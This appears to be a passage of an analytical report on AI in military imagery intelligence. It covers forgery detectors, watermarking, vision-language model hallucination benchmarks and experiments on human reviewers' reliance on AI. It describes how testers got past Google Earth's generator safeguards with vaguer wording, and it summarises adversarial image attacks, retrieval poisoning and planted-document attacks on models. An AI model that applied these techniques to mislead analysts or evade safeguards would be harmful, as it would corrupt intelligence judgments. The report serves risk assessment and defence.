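How far an analyst can trust an alarm depends on both the detector's accuracy and the share of incoming images that are forged. Suppose a headquarters runs DINOv3-sup on 100,000 images, of which 1 in 1,000 is forged. The forgery rate is invented, but the accuracies are those the Oak Ridge team measured.

| | Familiar collections and generators | New collections and generators |
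|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real / fake images | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.72 |
| Forgeries flagged, out of 100 | 99 | 72 |
| Genuine images flagged, out of 99,900 | 999 | 6,993 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 91% | 99% |

If the detector were used on unfamiliar material, analysts would have to examine about 97 genuine images for every forgery they found, and 28% of forgeries would raise no alarm. Even with 99% accuracy, ten in eleven alarms would be false. For half the alarms to be correct while the detector still caught 72% of forgeries, it could flag no more than about 7 genuine images in 10,000, compared with the 7 in 100 it actually flagged.

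Fakes are harder to detect in large images because many detectors shrink a picture before analysing it. Yerzhanuly's networks, for example, took images 224 pixels wide. Shrinking a scene 4,096 pixels wide to that size would reduce a 16-pixel truck to less than one pixel. Cutting the scene into tiles and checking each one would preserve more detail but could produce many false alarms. A scene of that size contains 256 tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, so a detector that wrongly flagged 7% of genuine tiles would produce about 18 false alarms for every authentic scene.

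The same detector is much more useful when there is already reason to doubt an image. Its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.72 / 0.07, or about 10. By Bayes' rule, an alarm raises a 0.1% probability that an image is fake to only 1%, but a 50% probability to 91%. So it makes more sense to run the tool on an image from an unknown account than on every image from an established supplier. A second detector would help less than multiplying the ratios suggests, because several detectors made errors on the same low-contrast images.

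### Google Earth's image generator

On 30 July 2026, Google added a button to Google Earth that gave the public a very easy way to make fake images that are mostly genuine. The button captured the user's current view of the map, and an AI model altered it according to a typed request. Horowitz (2026), in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, suggested using it to show pupils Pompeii before the eruption or to add a cabin to an empty lakeside plot.

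Researchers immediately tried more harmful requests. Henk van Ess, who specialises in open-source research, asked for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. "Nothing was refused", he said in NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). NPR's reporters generated an image of Iran's Kharg Island on fire, and a researcher at FAS generated one with a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one.

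Google had said that it blocked harmful topics. According to BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?*, BBC Verify ran into some blocks but got past them with vaguer wording. These were informal trials by people looking for failures, so they don't give a failure rate, but they show that the safeguards were easy to bypass.

Google withdrew the feature the next day. It said that people had shared screenshots that appeared to break its rules, and that it would work on stronger guardrails. Google also told Axios that other users never saw the generated images in the main Google Earth (*Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry*, 2026). This is only partly reassuring, because people can share screenshots outside Google Earth.

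### What a watermark can show

Google's other defence was that every generated image carried its SynthID watermark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. After a model has produced an image, one neural network changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a second network learns to recognise the change. During training, the developers crop, compress and otherwise alter the marked images so that the watermark survives ordinary handling. They set the detector's false-alarm rate well below 1%. This low rate is possible because the detector looks for a signal that Google added, whereas a general forgery detector must find whatever traces a forger left.

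The checks sometimes failed on the Google Earth fakes, and nobody has publicly established why. BOOM reports that Google's verification tool found no watermark in van Ess's images, that a commercial detector from Hive rated one as almost certainly not AI-generated, and that BBC Verify got Gemini, Google's chatbot, to call some fakes real.

Gemini had failed in another way a few weeks earlier. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that when a user uploaded several files in one chat, the chatbot gave every file the same result as the first. It therefore missed AI images and wrongly flagged genuine ones. Google said on 16 July, two weeks before the Google Earth launch, that it had fixed the fault, so this probably does not explain van Ess's result. The fault still shows that the software around a reliable detector can make its answers unreliable.

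When the detector works properly, finding a watermark is strong evidence that Google's AI made or edited at least part of the image, but it does not show that the important part is false. Someone might have used the AI to remove haze from a genuine photograph of a missile launcher. An adversary could also edit an authentic picture this way to discredit it. Gowal and colleagues list forged watermarks among the attacks they try to make difficult, and accept that perfect security is impossible.

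A missing watermark does not prove that an image is authentic, because the forger may have used another company's model, a freely available one on his own computer, or ordinary editing software. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that Gemini recognises only watermarks from Google's tools, even though other companies have begun to use SynthID. It also warns that repeated alterations can destroy the mark and that a very small edit may never carry a detectable one. Because of these exceptions, the page goes too far when it states that Google's AI did not create or edit an image if Gemini finds no watermark. The exception for small edits is the more serious one for an analyst worried about a single added vehicle.

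The watermark exposed the fake picture of the US base in Bahrain because its maker had used Google's tools, which a competent state forger would avoid.

### The images a military customer receives

All these detection tests used public photographs, mostly in ordinary colour. For their first dataset, the Oak Ridge researchers chose images with only red, green and blue channels because existing AI models for inserting objects require that format. The satellites also record other bands, such as near-infrared, and the supplier can deliver them with details of how the satellite took the picture. Cryptographic signatures could add evidence of a file's origin.

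A forger would have to make an added aircraft look right in every band and agree with all this information. Forgery should therefore be harder in the full product than in a colour copy, and a detector that used the extra data might do better than the Oak Ridge results suggest. But most of the detectors tested made errors on genuine images from an unfamiliar collection, so a buyer would need to test any detector on its own suppliers' products, with known forgeries inserted. The advantage also disappears if the analyst receives only a screenshot in a briefing or a copy from social media.

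None of these tests included radar images like the one in the cable case. Yerzhanuly leaves them to future work.

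## Tests of AI models that interpret imagery and reports

An authentic image can lead to a false report if the model that interprets it makes a mistake. A forgery detector can't catch this kind of mistake, because the image is real. To measure how often models make such mistakes, researchers give vision-language models (VLMs) images with known contents and grade the answers.

### How an overhead image becomes a sentence

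A VLM usually has three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A connecting module converts these numbers into a form the language model can use. The language model then writes its answer piece by piece, based on the converted image, the user's question and what it has written so far.

Errors can begin in any of these parts. A truck in a satellite image may fill only a fraction of a patch, so the encoder may lose it. The language model is trained to produce text that is likely to come next. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* that this training does not explicitly require the text to agree with the picture. If most descriptions of ports mention cranes, a model may mention cranes at a port that has none.

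In Liu and colleagues' examples, models describe a swing-like structure that does not exist, miss vehicles entering a car park, and get a vehicle's position wrong. A model can also reach the right answer through false reasoning. An analyst might receive a correct statement that a garrison is active, supported by a row of nonexistent trucks that a colleague might later include in a vehicle count.

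*RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also covers errors about the image as a whole. One model mistook a greyscale image for a colour one and then reported ten buildings where there was farmland. Another described a railway station as a large industrial complex. The paper also traces one wrong answer through a model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. The correct answer, "No", had a high probability in several earlier layers, but "Yes" overtook it in the last one. In that case, the model seems to have extracted the right information from the image and lost it while producing the answer. This is only one example, but it suggests that a better camera would not prevent every error.

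### Scores on overhead images

Zhou and colleagues built a test of 2,023 questions about aerial and satellite images of places such as airports, harbours and storage tanks. Some questions were deliberately misleading, for example asking where the ship is when the image shows none. Experts graded 300 answers from each of seven models, giving half marks when they could not tell whether an answer was right. The models scored between 36% and 69%.

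Three of the seven models were general models and four were specialized for overhead imagery. A general model, mPLUG-Owl3, scored highest at 69%, followed by a specialized model, VHM, at 68%. The two lowest scores came from specialized models. All seven models are small and now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. The types of error are more useful because they show what to test for.

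*RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test and closer to military work. It collects 10,738 optical images of military sites in 24 countries, including launch sites, radar stations, ports and barracks. The lead authors work at China's National University of Defense Technology, and some of the images come from Planet Labs, which also supplies NATO. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, drafted many of the questions and answers, and people checked them. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

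The table shows some of the results for 43 VLMs, as percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Average of 43 models | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a change between images | 68 | 94 | 87 |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 70 | 93 | 89 |
| Reject a target that is not there | 83 | 89 | 87 |
| Answer from a partly hidden image | 56 | 61 | 80 or 83 |
| Answer from a noisy image | 54 | 54 | 72 |
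| Count objects | 41 | 59 | 59 |
| Infer what a site is used for | 29 | 40 | 67 |
| Draw a box around a described target | 5 | 50 | 0 |

(Lai and colleagues give two figures for Gemini-3-Flash on partly hidden images.)

A model that correctly identifies 94% of changes could help with the kind of monitoring that SINBAD does. However, a real garrison may go weeks without a change, and the test does not show how many false alarms the model would raise in that time. Among the multiple-choice questions, models did worst on those about a site's purpose, such as logistics, training or reconnaissance. Their average score was barely better than guessing, and even the best model got a third of these questions wrong, although this is the contextual analysis that a commander most needs.

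Models recognised that a target was absent far more reliably than they answered questions about noisy or partly hidden images. Lai and colleagues conclude that avoiding a false detection is easier than recognising a real object from poor evidence. This conclusion is plausible, but two details weaken the comparison.

A model can do well at rejecting absent targets simply by answering "no" too often. The Chinese model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 99% on that task but only 52% on a separate one that asked whether particular objects were present. Lai and colleagues mixed some real targets into the rejection test but reported a single score, so readers can't tell how many real targets each model rejected. GPT-5.4's results are more reassuring, at 89% on the first task and 86% on the second. Intelligence staff need a model that can both recognize real targets and reject absent ones, because missing a real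 launcher can matter as much as reporting one that isn't there.

The published tables also do not give scores for the same questions on undamaged images. The models averaged 54% under noise, but on ordinary images they also averaged only 54% when classifying scenes and 50% when identifying a scene's main theme. Noise may therefore have lowered their scores only a little.

Gemini-3-Flash's score of zero for drawing boxes is also suspicious. Many Qwen models scored at or near zero, yet one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, correctly located 54% of targets in another research team's test. The images differ, but such a large gap looks more like a mismatch in how the models write coordinates than an inability to find the target. Such a mismatch would still matter in practice, because software that misreads the coordinates will put the box in the wrong place.

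Other limitations also make these results unsuitable for ranking models, though they can still show broad patterns. The 43 models include a few small ones designed to read documents, which scored close to zero on most tasks and pulled down the averages. Two unrelated models have identical scores on every task but one, probably because of a copying error. The collection contains only military sites, so the results cannot show how often a model would mistake a civilian port for a naval one.

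Lai and colleagues also scored written descriptions by how closely they resembled a reference text. DeepSeek-OCR, one of the document readers, scored 89 out of 100 on this measure but identified the main theme of only 0.2% of the scenes. A description can evidently resemble the reference text without showing that the model understood the image. Anyone buying a system because of such a score should ask how the supplier measured it.

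### Newer models and simple visual questions

Frontier models can still fail at tasks that people find simple, and a single try may not reveal the failure. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) therefore checks whether a model answers elementary questions correctly on repeated runs and in closely related versions of the same questions. A more lenient method gives credit if the model succeeds at least once in several tries.

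The two methods can give very different results for the same model. A model with an independent 80% chance of answering a question correctly on each try would almost always succeed at least once in five tries, but would get all five right only about a third of the time.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found that models were consistently weak at tasks people find easy. It contains 2,876 short questions in seven categories, from reading text in a picture to tracking objects. Its developers checked the visual evidence for each answer, so a wrong answer probably reflects poor perception rather than a misunderstood question.

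Neither test is about satellite images, but the method of *Humanity's First Exam* suggests a simple precaution. An analyst can ask the model the same question several times in different words and look again if the answers differ. Matching answers may still be wrong, because the model can repeat the same mistake.

### Fog and reworded questions

*RemoteShield* (Min, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison with undamaged images that RRS-10K lacks. The researchers took about 12,000 test questions, added simulated cloud and fog to the images, and had a language model rewrite the questions as people might ask them. Some were rambling, some were in note form, and some sounded like a person under operational pressure. People checked that the meaning had not changed. The tests did not include deliberate attempts to deceive the models.

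The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after these changes.

| Model | Classify a scene | Answer a question | Locate an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoChat | 65.4 → 39.3 | 81.0 → 49.0 | 25.2 → 7.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 68.2 → 63.3 | 71.4 → 58.3 | 54.0 → 49.4 |
| RemoteShield | 75.1 → 70.7 | 89.5 → 86.7 | 68.5 → 64.4 |

When tested with fog and reworded questions together, GeoChat, a specialist model for overhead images, lost between 40% and 71% of its original score, while the general model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct lost between 7% and 18%. On ordinary questions, GeoChat led by ten points before these changes and trailed by nine points after them. A buyer who compared the models only on clear images and the original questions would therefore have chosen the one that performed worse in bad conditions. The results do not show whether the fog or the rewording did more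 damage.

Min and colleagues built their own model, RemoteShield, by training Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to prefer the same good answer whether the input was clean or damaged. Damaged inputs lowered its score by only 3% to 6%. This is a real improvement, though the training used the same kinds of fog and rewording as the test. The model also handled one change that was not in its training, the replacement of some English letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones.

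RemoteShield's training improved its score for locating objects, but in this test it did not reduce the loss caused by heavier fog. As Min and colleagues increased the strength of the fog from 0.10 to 0.85 on their scale, RemoteShield's score fell from 69% to 51% and the original model's fell from 54% to 36%, a loss of about 18 percentage points for each.

### Images altered to mislead a model

In an adversarial attack, a hostile actor makes small changes to an image that push a model towards a wrong answer, often without a person noticing any difference. For example, an analyst may see an ordinary housing estate while the model labels it a car park. The forgeries in the previous section, by contrast, are meant to change what a person sees.

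Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GeoThreat*, tested a demanding version of this attack, in which they tried to make each model describe a false scene they had chosen. They had no access to the inner workings of the models they attacked, so they prepared the altered images with other, publicly available models and relied on the alterations also working on the target models. They used 500 pairs of images, and each image in a pair served once as the original and once as the false scene.

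The attack steered GPT-5-mini's description towards the false scene in 50% of cases in one direction and 71% in the other. For the other five models, two of which were specialised for overhead imagery, the figures ranged from 71% to 88%. None of the descriptions of unaltered images matched the false scene. The best earlier method in the comparison succeeded against GPT-5-mini in only 30% and 39% of cases, so these attacks have been improving.

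For each attack, an AI judge scored how similar the model's description was to its description of the false scene, and any score above 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success. Some successes may therefore be partial, such as a description that mixes features of both scenes. The images were also small, at 224 pixels square, and showed ordinary land use instead of military sites.

All of this happened digitally. The researchers also added the fog in RemoteShield and the noise and masking in RRS-10K to image files by computer. An adversary who wanted the same effect from something on the ground, such as a pattern on a roof, would need it to survive distance, changing light, the atmosphere and the satellite's processing, and none of these results shows that it could.

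To use the digital attack against NATO, an adversary would have to alter the file between the sensor and the model. This should be difficult with an image that arrives directly from a supplier with a valid cryptographic signature. It would be easy with a picture on social media, which the adversary could alter before posting. RemoteShield was trained to handle fog and awkward questions, so its results are not evidence of protection against this attack.

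### When the wrong text arrives with the image

A retrieval system can use the image itself as the search query and then give the VLM both the image and the texts it finds. This gives an adversary another way to influence the answer.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, attacked the search by altering only the image. They added patterns resembling cloud and haze to make the search software fetch texts about weather instead of texts about the scene. They did not alter the database or the model that wrote the answer, but they used the search models to prepare the images.

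The test covered 700 images and five search models. On the most vulnerable model, altering the images raised the share of searches that returned a weather text among the top five results from 0.7% to 43%. On the other four, the share rose from less than 1% to between 9% and 39%. Random cloud-like patterns raised it to only 6% on the most vulnerable model, so ordinary cloud is unlikely to have the same effect. Compressing, resizing or slightly blurring the altered images did not remove the effect.

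Han and colleagues then took the 303 cases in which the attack had worked on the most vulnerable search model and gave the images and retrieved texts to six VLMs. Qwen2.5-VL was the worst affected, with false weather in 61% of its answers, compared with 30% for LLaVA-1.5. The 61% applies only to these cases, which the researchers chose because the search had already failed, and is not the attack's overall success rate. That is about 186 answers, or 27% of the original 700 images, without counting any errors among the images they left out.

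Even that figure is hard to interpret. The altered images did contain something that looked like haze, so a model that mentioned haze might have been following the misleading text or describing the image. LLaVA-1.5 described false weather in only 4% of its answers when the images had random cloud patterns, which suggests that the text contributed a good deal, but the two sets of images also looked different. Giving a model the original image with the misleading text would separate the two causes.

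If a model falsely reports that haze obscures an airfield, a busy analyst has a reason not to open the image. An adversary could hide an aircraft by causing such an error, without removing the aircraft from the image.

An adversary who can add documents to the database can mislead the system without altering an image. Han and colleagues cite two earlier attacks, PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison, as evidence that planted documents can change what a text-based system retrieves and so make its answers misleading. In a closed archive of vetted reports, a false document would first have to pass the vetting. Planting one is much easier if the database automatically collects public posts, because publishing it may be enough. The risk to MSS NATO therefore depends partly on whether its search software keeps social media reports apart from military data.

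### False assumptions in the question

Misleading text can also come from the user. An officer who asks "Where is the launcher?" implies that there is one. Zhou and colleagues included such questions because models tend to accept the assumption, partly because they were trained on data in which "yes" is usually the right answer.

When Zhou and colleagues warned the models that a question might mention things that were not in the image, Qwen2-VL's overall score rose from 70% to 75%, VHM's from 61% to 66%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 50% to 57%. An AI model graded the responses against the correct answers. However, VHM became slightly worse at describing how objects related to one another. Adding the warning takes almost no effort, and an organisation could add it to every question automatically.

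Zhou and colleagues had more success with LLaVA-1.5 when they also made it describe the whole image before answering, which brought its score to 61%. They report in their abstract a gain of 21.63 percentage points, but their detailed results show a rise of about 11 points, which is 21.63% of the original score. The extra step had almost no effect on Qwen2-VL's score and slightly reduced VHM's, so a method that helps a weak model may be of little use to a strong one.

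Another sensible precaution is to ask a neutral question, such as "What vehicles are visible, if any?" The question "Where is the launcher?" assumes that a launcher is present and may lead the model to report one. An analyst can also ask both questions and compare the answers.

### Training models to correct themselves

Developers can also train models to hallucinate less. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL on 30,000 questions and answers. Half of the questions contained false assumptions, which the answers corrected. The model's score rose from 70% to 77%, and it improved most at recognising the type of image.

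Liu and colleagues went further by training a separate model to detect and explain hallucinations. During training, the main model wrote an answer, received the separate model's criticism and corrected its errors. If the answer was correct but the reasoning was false, the system prompted the main model to revise only the reasoning. This addresses the earlier problem of a model supporting a correct conclusion with trucks that did not exist.

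Liu and colleagues applied the method to three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model and tested each on four sets of questions about overhead images. The average score rose from 47% to 59% for the smallest model, from 65% to 71% for the middle one, and from 69% to 72% for the largest. But the largest model's score on one of the four sets fell from 62% to 58%. They suggest that training a model to stick to the evidence may make it too cautious for some questions. The gains are worthwhile, but they are smaller for better models, and even the best model still gets more than a quarter of the questions wrong on average.

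An organisation might instead leave the main model unchanged and use a second model to check its answers. Zhou and colleagues tested two such checkers. The first, a large commercial model accessed over the internet, also received the correct answers, and its overall scores differed from the experts' by an average of 6%. The second, a small model that could run on a local computer, did not receive the correct answers, and its scores differed by 28%.

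The local checker approved many answers that the experts rejected, and it gave all seven models higher scores than the experts did. It scored GeoChat at 69%, for example, compared with the experts' 44%. This is a serious weakness for military use, because the local checker is the version a headquarters could more realistically use. A headquarters cannot send classified images to an outside service, and nobody has the correct answer to a question about last night's image. The local checker did much better on data similar to its training material, where it was right 87% of the time.

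### What carries over to a classified network

NATO has not said which Mistral and Meta models run on MSS NATO, and neither company's own VLMs are among the 43 tested in RRS-10K. The closest model tested is LLaVA-v1.6-mistral-7b, which other developers built by joining an image encoder to an early Mistral language model. It averaged 36%, but this is very weak evidence of how well Mistral's current models would perform.

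Some errors should be rarer on a military system. A supplier's file normally states which sensor took the image and at what resolution, so the software can give the model these details and it doesn't have to infer them. A current frontier model should also outperform most of the small models in these tests. If a military system uses only signed images and vetted reports, an adversary will find it harder to insert the kind of altered file that misled GPT-5-mini.

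However, carefully selected training data can also make a model worse in some conditions. Min and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct only on clean images and questions. Its score for locating objects rose from 54% to 56% on clean images, but fell from 49% to 46% on foggy images with reworded questions. If NATO trained a model on an archive of its clearest images, the model might likewise do well in acceptance tests but perform poorly in a Baltic winter.

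The susceptibility to attack seems more likely to carry over than any particular score. Fu and colleagues' altered images misled six models, including a commercial one, none of which had been used to make the images. Keeping a model's name secret may therefore offer limited protection, because an attacker does not need to know exactly which model is in use.

These results are even less useful to NATO for judging how models handle radar, because RRS-10K uses optical images and Zhou and colleagues' test uses colour and greyscale photographs. A model that can count parked aircraft in a sunlit photograph may be unable to interpret the bright patches in a radar image of ships over a cable.

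NATO could measure much of this itself with old images of sites whose true state it later established. The test would need to include hazy images, civilian sites and places where nothing happened. NATO would also need to repeat it whenever a supplier changed the model, because a newer model can perform worse. On the noisy images in RRS-10K, GPT-4o answered 80% of the questions correctly, while the newer GPT-5.4 answered 54% correctly.

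## Experiments on people who review AI output

Zuber and Herr rely on human oversight to catch the software's mistakes. A reviewer needs time to check an answer, access to the evidence behind it, the competence to recognise a mistake and the authority to act on it. If an officer in the cable case reads "the tanker slowed over the cable" thirty seconds before a briefing, without the radar image, he has neither the time nor the evidence to check the sentence before approving or rejecting it.

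Reviewers can rely on AI output too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or without adequate checking. Under-reliance, also called algorithm aversion, means rejecting advice that is right. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance as the share of the machine's wrong answers that the person agrees with, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that the person contradicts.

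People have died both when operators relied on faulty automated output and when they rejected correct output. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people after faults in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification. The established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew had rejected correct output from the ship's combat system.

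### Advice on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn's 2024 study tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Britain, China, Russia and the United States. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each, and decided whether the aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

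People's response to AI advice varied with their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors held constant, those with the least background changed their answers 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

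These differences are modest, and they measure willingness to change an answer, including from wrong to right. Many participants were also close to guessing, which gave them little reason to defend their first answer. In five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers, when guessing would average 2.5. After AI advice, participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got every practice round wrong.

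Kahn and colleagues ran the same test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The table covers the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, and only cases in which the AI contradicted their first answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these cases | 3.9% | 9.0% |
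| Rejected right advice, as a share of all these cases | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of cases with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were about half as likely to follow wrong advice but no more willing to accept correct advice. Participants rejected correct advice more often than the 44% and 45% suggest, because those shares also include cases in which the advice was wrong. A rough calculation from the table suggests that when the AI was right and the participant was wrong, participants in both groups kept their own answer 80% to 90% of the time.

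This stubbornness did the cadets little harm, because the AI was right only half the time and they had scored 77% in practice. It would do more harm to an analyst whose software was usually right.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of the time) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). The adviser was wrong just as often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues see the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but it would be one only if the label had reflected the adviser's accuracy. An officer told that MSS NATO has full security accreditation might likewise trust its answers too much.

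Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' advantage. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because the public respondents answered three years earlier and came from nine countries, while the cadets were volunteers at one selective academy.

### Intelligence analysts with unlimited time

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, asked 32 US government intelligence analysts to tell real photographs of people from AI-generated ones. The analysts got only 72% right, even with unlimited time and the ability to zoom in.

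An expert then gave the analysts 30 minutes of training on signs of AI generation, such as malformed hands and inconsistent shadows. Their accuracy on a new set of images rose by 9 percentage points. Most of the gain came from wrongly rejecting fewer real photographs, on which accuracy rose by 14 points. Earlier courses had often made people reject more real images. One that Kamali and colleagues cite improved detection of fake faces by nearly 20 points but reduced accuracy on real faces by 5.

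The sample was small, so the true overall gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points. The second test came straight after the training, so the results do not show how long the improvement lasted. After training, the analysts still got almost one image in five wrong. They judged each image on its own, without a second image of the same scene for comparison.

More evidence can also overwhelm professionals. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studied financial analysts after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023. Analysts who adopted it drew on 40% more distinct sources, but their forecast errors rose by 59%, especially when they were under heavy mental load. Because this was a natural experiment, adopters may have differed from other analysts in ways that affected their accuracy, although further checks linked the effect to FactSet's platform.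 The study covered forecasts of company earnings, not military intelligence, but it suggests a risk in giving NATO analysts many more sources under time pressure. It also fits Heuer's argument that extra information does not reliably improve judgment.

### Explanations, sources and confidence scores

Developers often try to help reviewers by making a model explain its answer, but the explanation can make reviewers less accurate when the answer is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people labelled items with several kinds of AI assistance or none. The table, calculated from the published statistics, shows how much the assistance lowered their odds of a correct label when the model was wrong.

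| What people saw | Reduction in the odds of a correct label |
|---|---|
| The model's judgment, reasoning and evidence | 54% |
| The same, with a confidence score | 47% |
| The model's judgment and a confidence score | 30% |

The reduction was smaller and not statistically significant when people saw only the judgment, or assistance without it. A wrong answer therefore seems to do more harm when it comes with a persuasive argument.

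Showing people sources has produced better results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared LLM answers. Explanations increased reliance on correct answers more than sources did, but sources also reduced reliance on wrong ones. This supports giving reviewers the underlying evidence, so they can check something the model did not write. In an intelligence report, that could mean the original image with the disputed vehicle marked, the image's date and the grade of its source. If the image is forged, however, a link to it would not by itself expose the forgery.

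Other experiments found that explanations made little difference. *From Text to Trust* reports that LLM-written analysis did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people making parole decisions agreed with the AI 59% of the time without explanations and 57% with them, not a significant difference. The agreement rate includes agreement with both right and wrong advice, so even a large fall would not have shown that people were reviewing the advice better.

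Hiding the model's answer at first may help reviewers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the model got right, but by a statistically insignificant 5 points on those it got wrong. People who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answer did not show this pattern. An analyst could, for example, count the trucks in a garrison before looking at the model's count.

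Some designers use prompts to force people to think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such prompts with AI-written plans, some with planted errors. People who received a "what if" prompt judged the plans most accurately. Those who received a prompt about assumptions, or both prompts, did worse than people who received none. A military buyer should therefore test a prompt before making it compulsory.

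An earlier experiment, *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), required some operators to interact with the figures behind an AI's recommended route. They did somewhat better than operators who only looked at the recommendation, but the difference was not statistically significant, even though the researchers had designed the AI's errors for novices to detect. Neither experiment tested a compulsory delay, so neither shows whether making an officer wait a minute before approving a target would help.

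People's work habits may also show whether they are checking an AI's output. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a study that planted false information in an LLM's answers. People who relied on the model too much kept going back to its answers. Those who were less overreliant tended to read the task carefully first and to work more independently once they had verified an answer. These habits may be signs of a careful person rather than causes of good review, so teaching them might not improve review.

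### The US Air Force's battle-management trials

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI tools with battle managers, the people who coordinate aircraft and weapons during an operation. In most of these trials, called DASH, software teams have about two weeks to build a tool for one part of the job. A follow-up called MASH linked several tools. The figures below come from the Air Force and its officers.

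| Trial | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, summer 2025 | Planning seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in about 16 minutes for people | "On par" with people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Up to 90% faster than people, who took about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of people's |
| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure published |

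*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, 2025) describes DASH 2 more positively than Major General Robert Claude did when he spoke to reporters. Claude said that some of the AI's plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true, because people make planning errors too. However, subtle errors are harder for a reviewer to catch.

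The tools' speed makes review even harder. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours. Staff would probably look only at the few solutions that the software ranked highest, so the ranking would determine which ones they saw.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the official DASH 3 results. Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force wing whose squadron hosted the trial. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, added caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately stressed the human planners and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant had only two years' training. The company behind the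 97% tool had reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could use them, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

DASH 3 therefore shows that the best of several tools can outperform overloaded people on an unfamiliar task when the data is carefully prepared. The result is useful for planning, but NATO could not count on such clean data if it combined commercial images with social media posts.

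None of these accounts mentions deceptive inputs or reports how many of the AI's bad plans the operators caught. Henley quotes Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first but came to trust the software after seeing some plans that were "about 80% solutions". Her growing trust was beneficial only if she could still find what was wrong with or missing from those plans.

Practice may also explain some of the crews' improvement with the new software. ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers US government contracting, describes a DASH experiment in which crews first worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then through a similar one with the new software.

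The trial closest to NATO's system was Capstone 2025, in which US, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand personnel used several Palantir products, including Maven Smart System. According to DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management*, the organisers added bad weather, closed air bases and more capable threats. An officer said the software supported faster and more accurate decisions, but the article gives no figures.

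MASH linked three tools: one identified possible targets, another matched weapons to them, and a third wrote plans. If the first tool mistook a decoy for a launcher, the others could build a sensible plan to attack it, and a reviewer who saw only the plan would have little reason to suspect an error. The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared.

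Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a more recent DASH trial but again gives no accuracy figures. In it, Ohlund said that the Air Force was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such trials could usefully include false sensor data.

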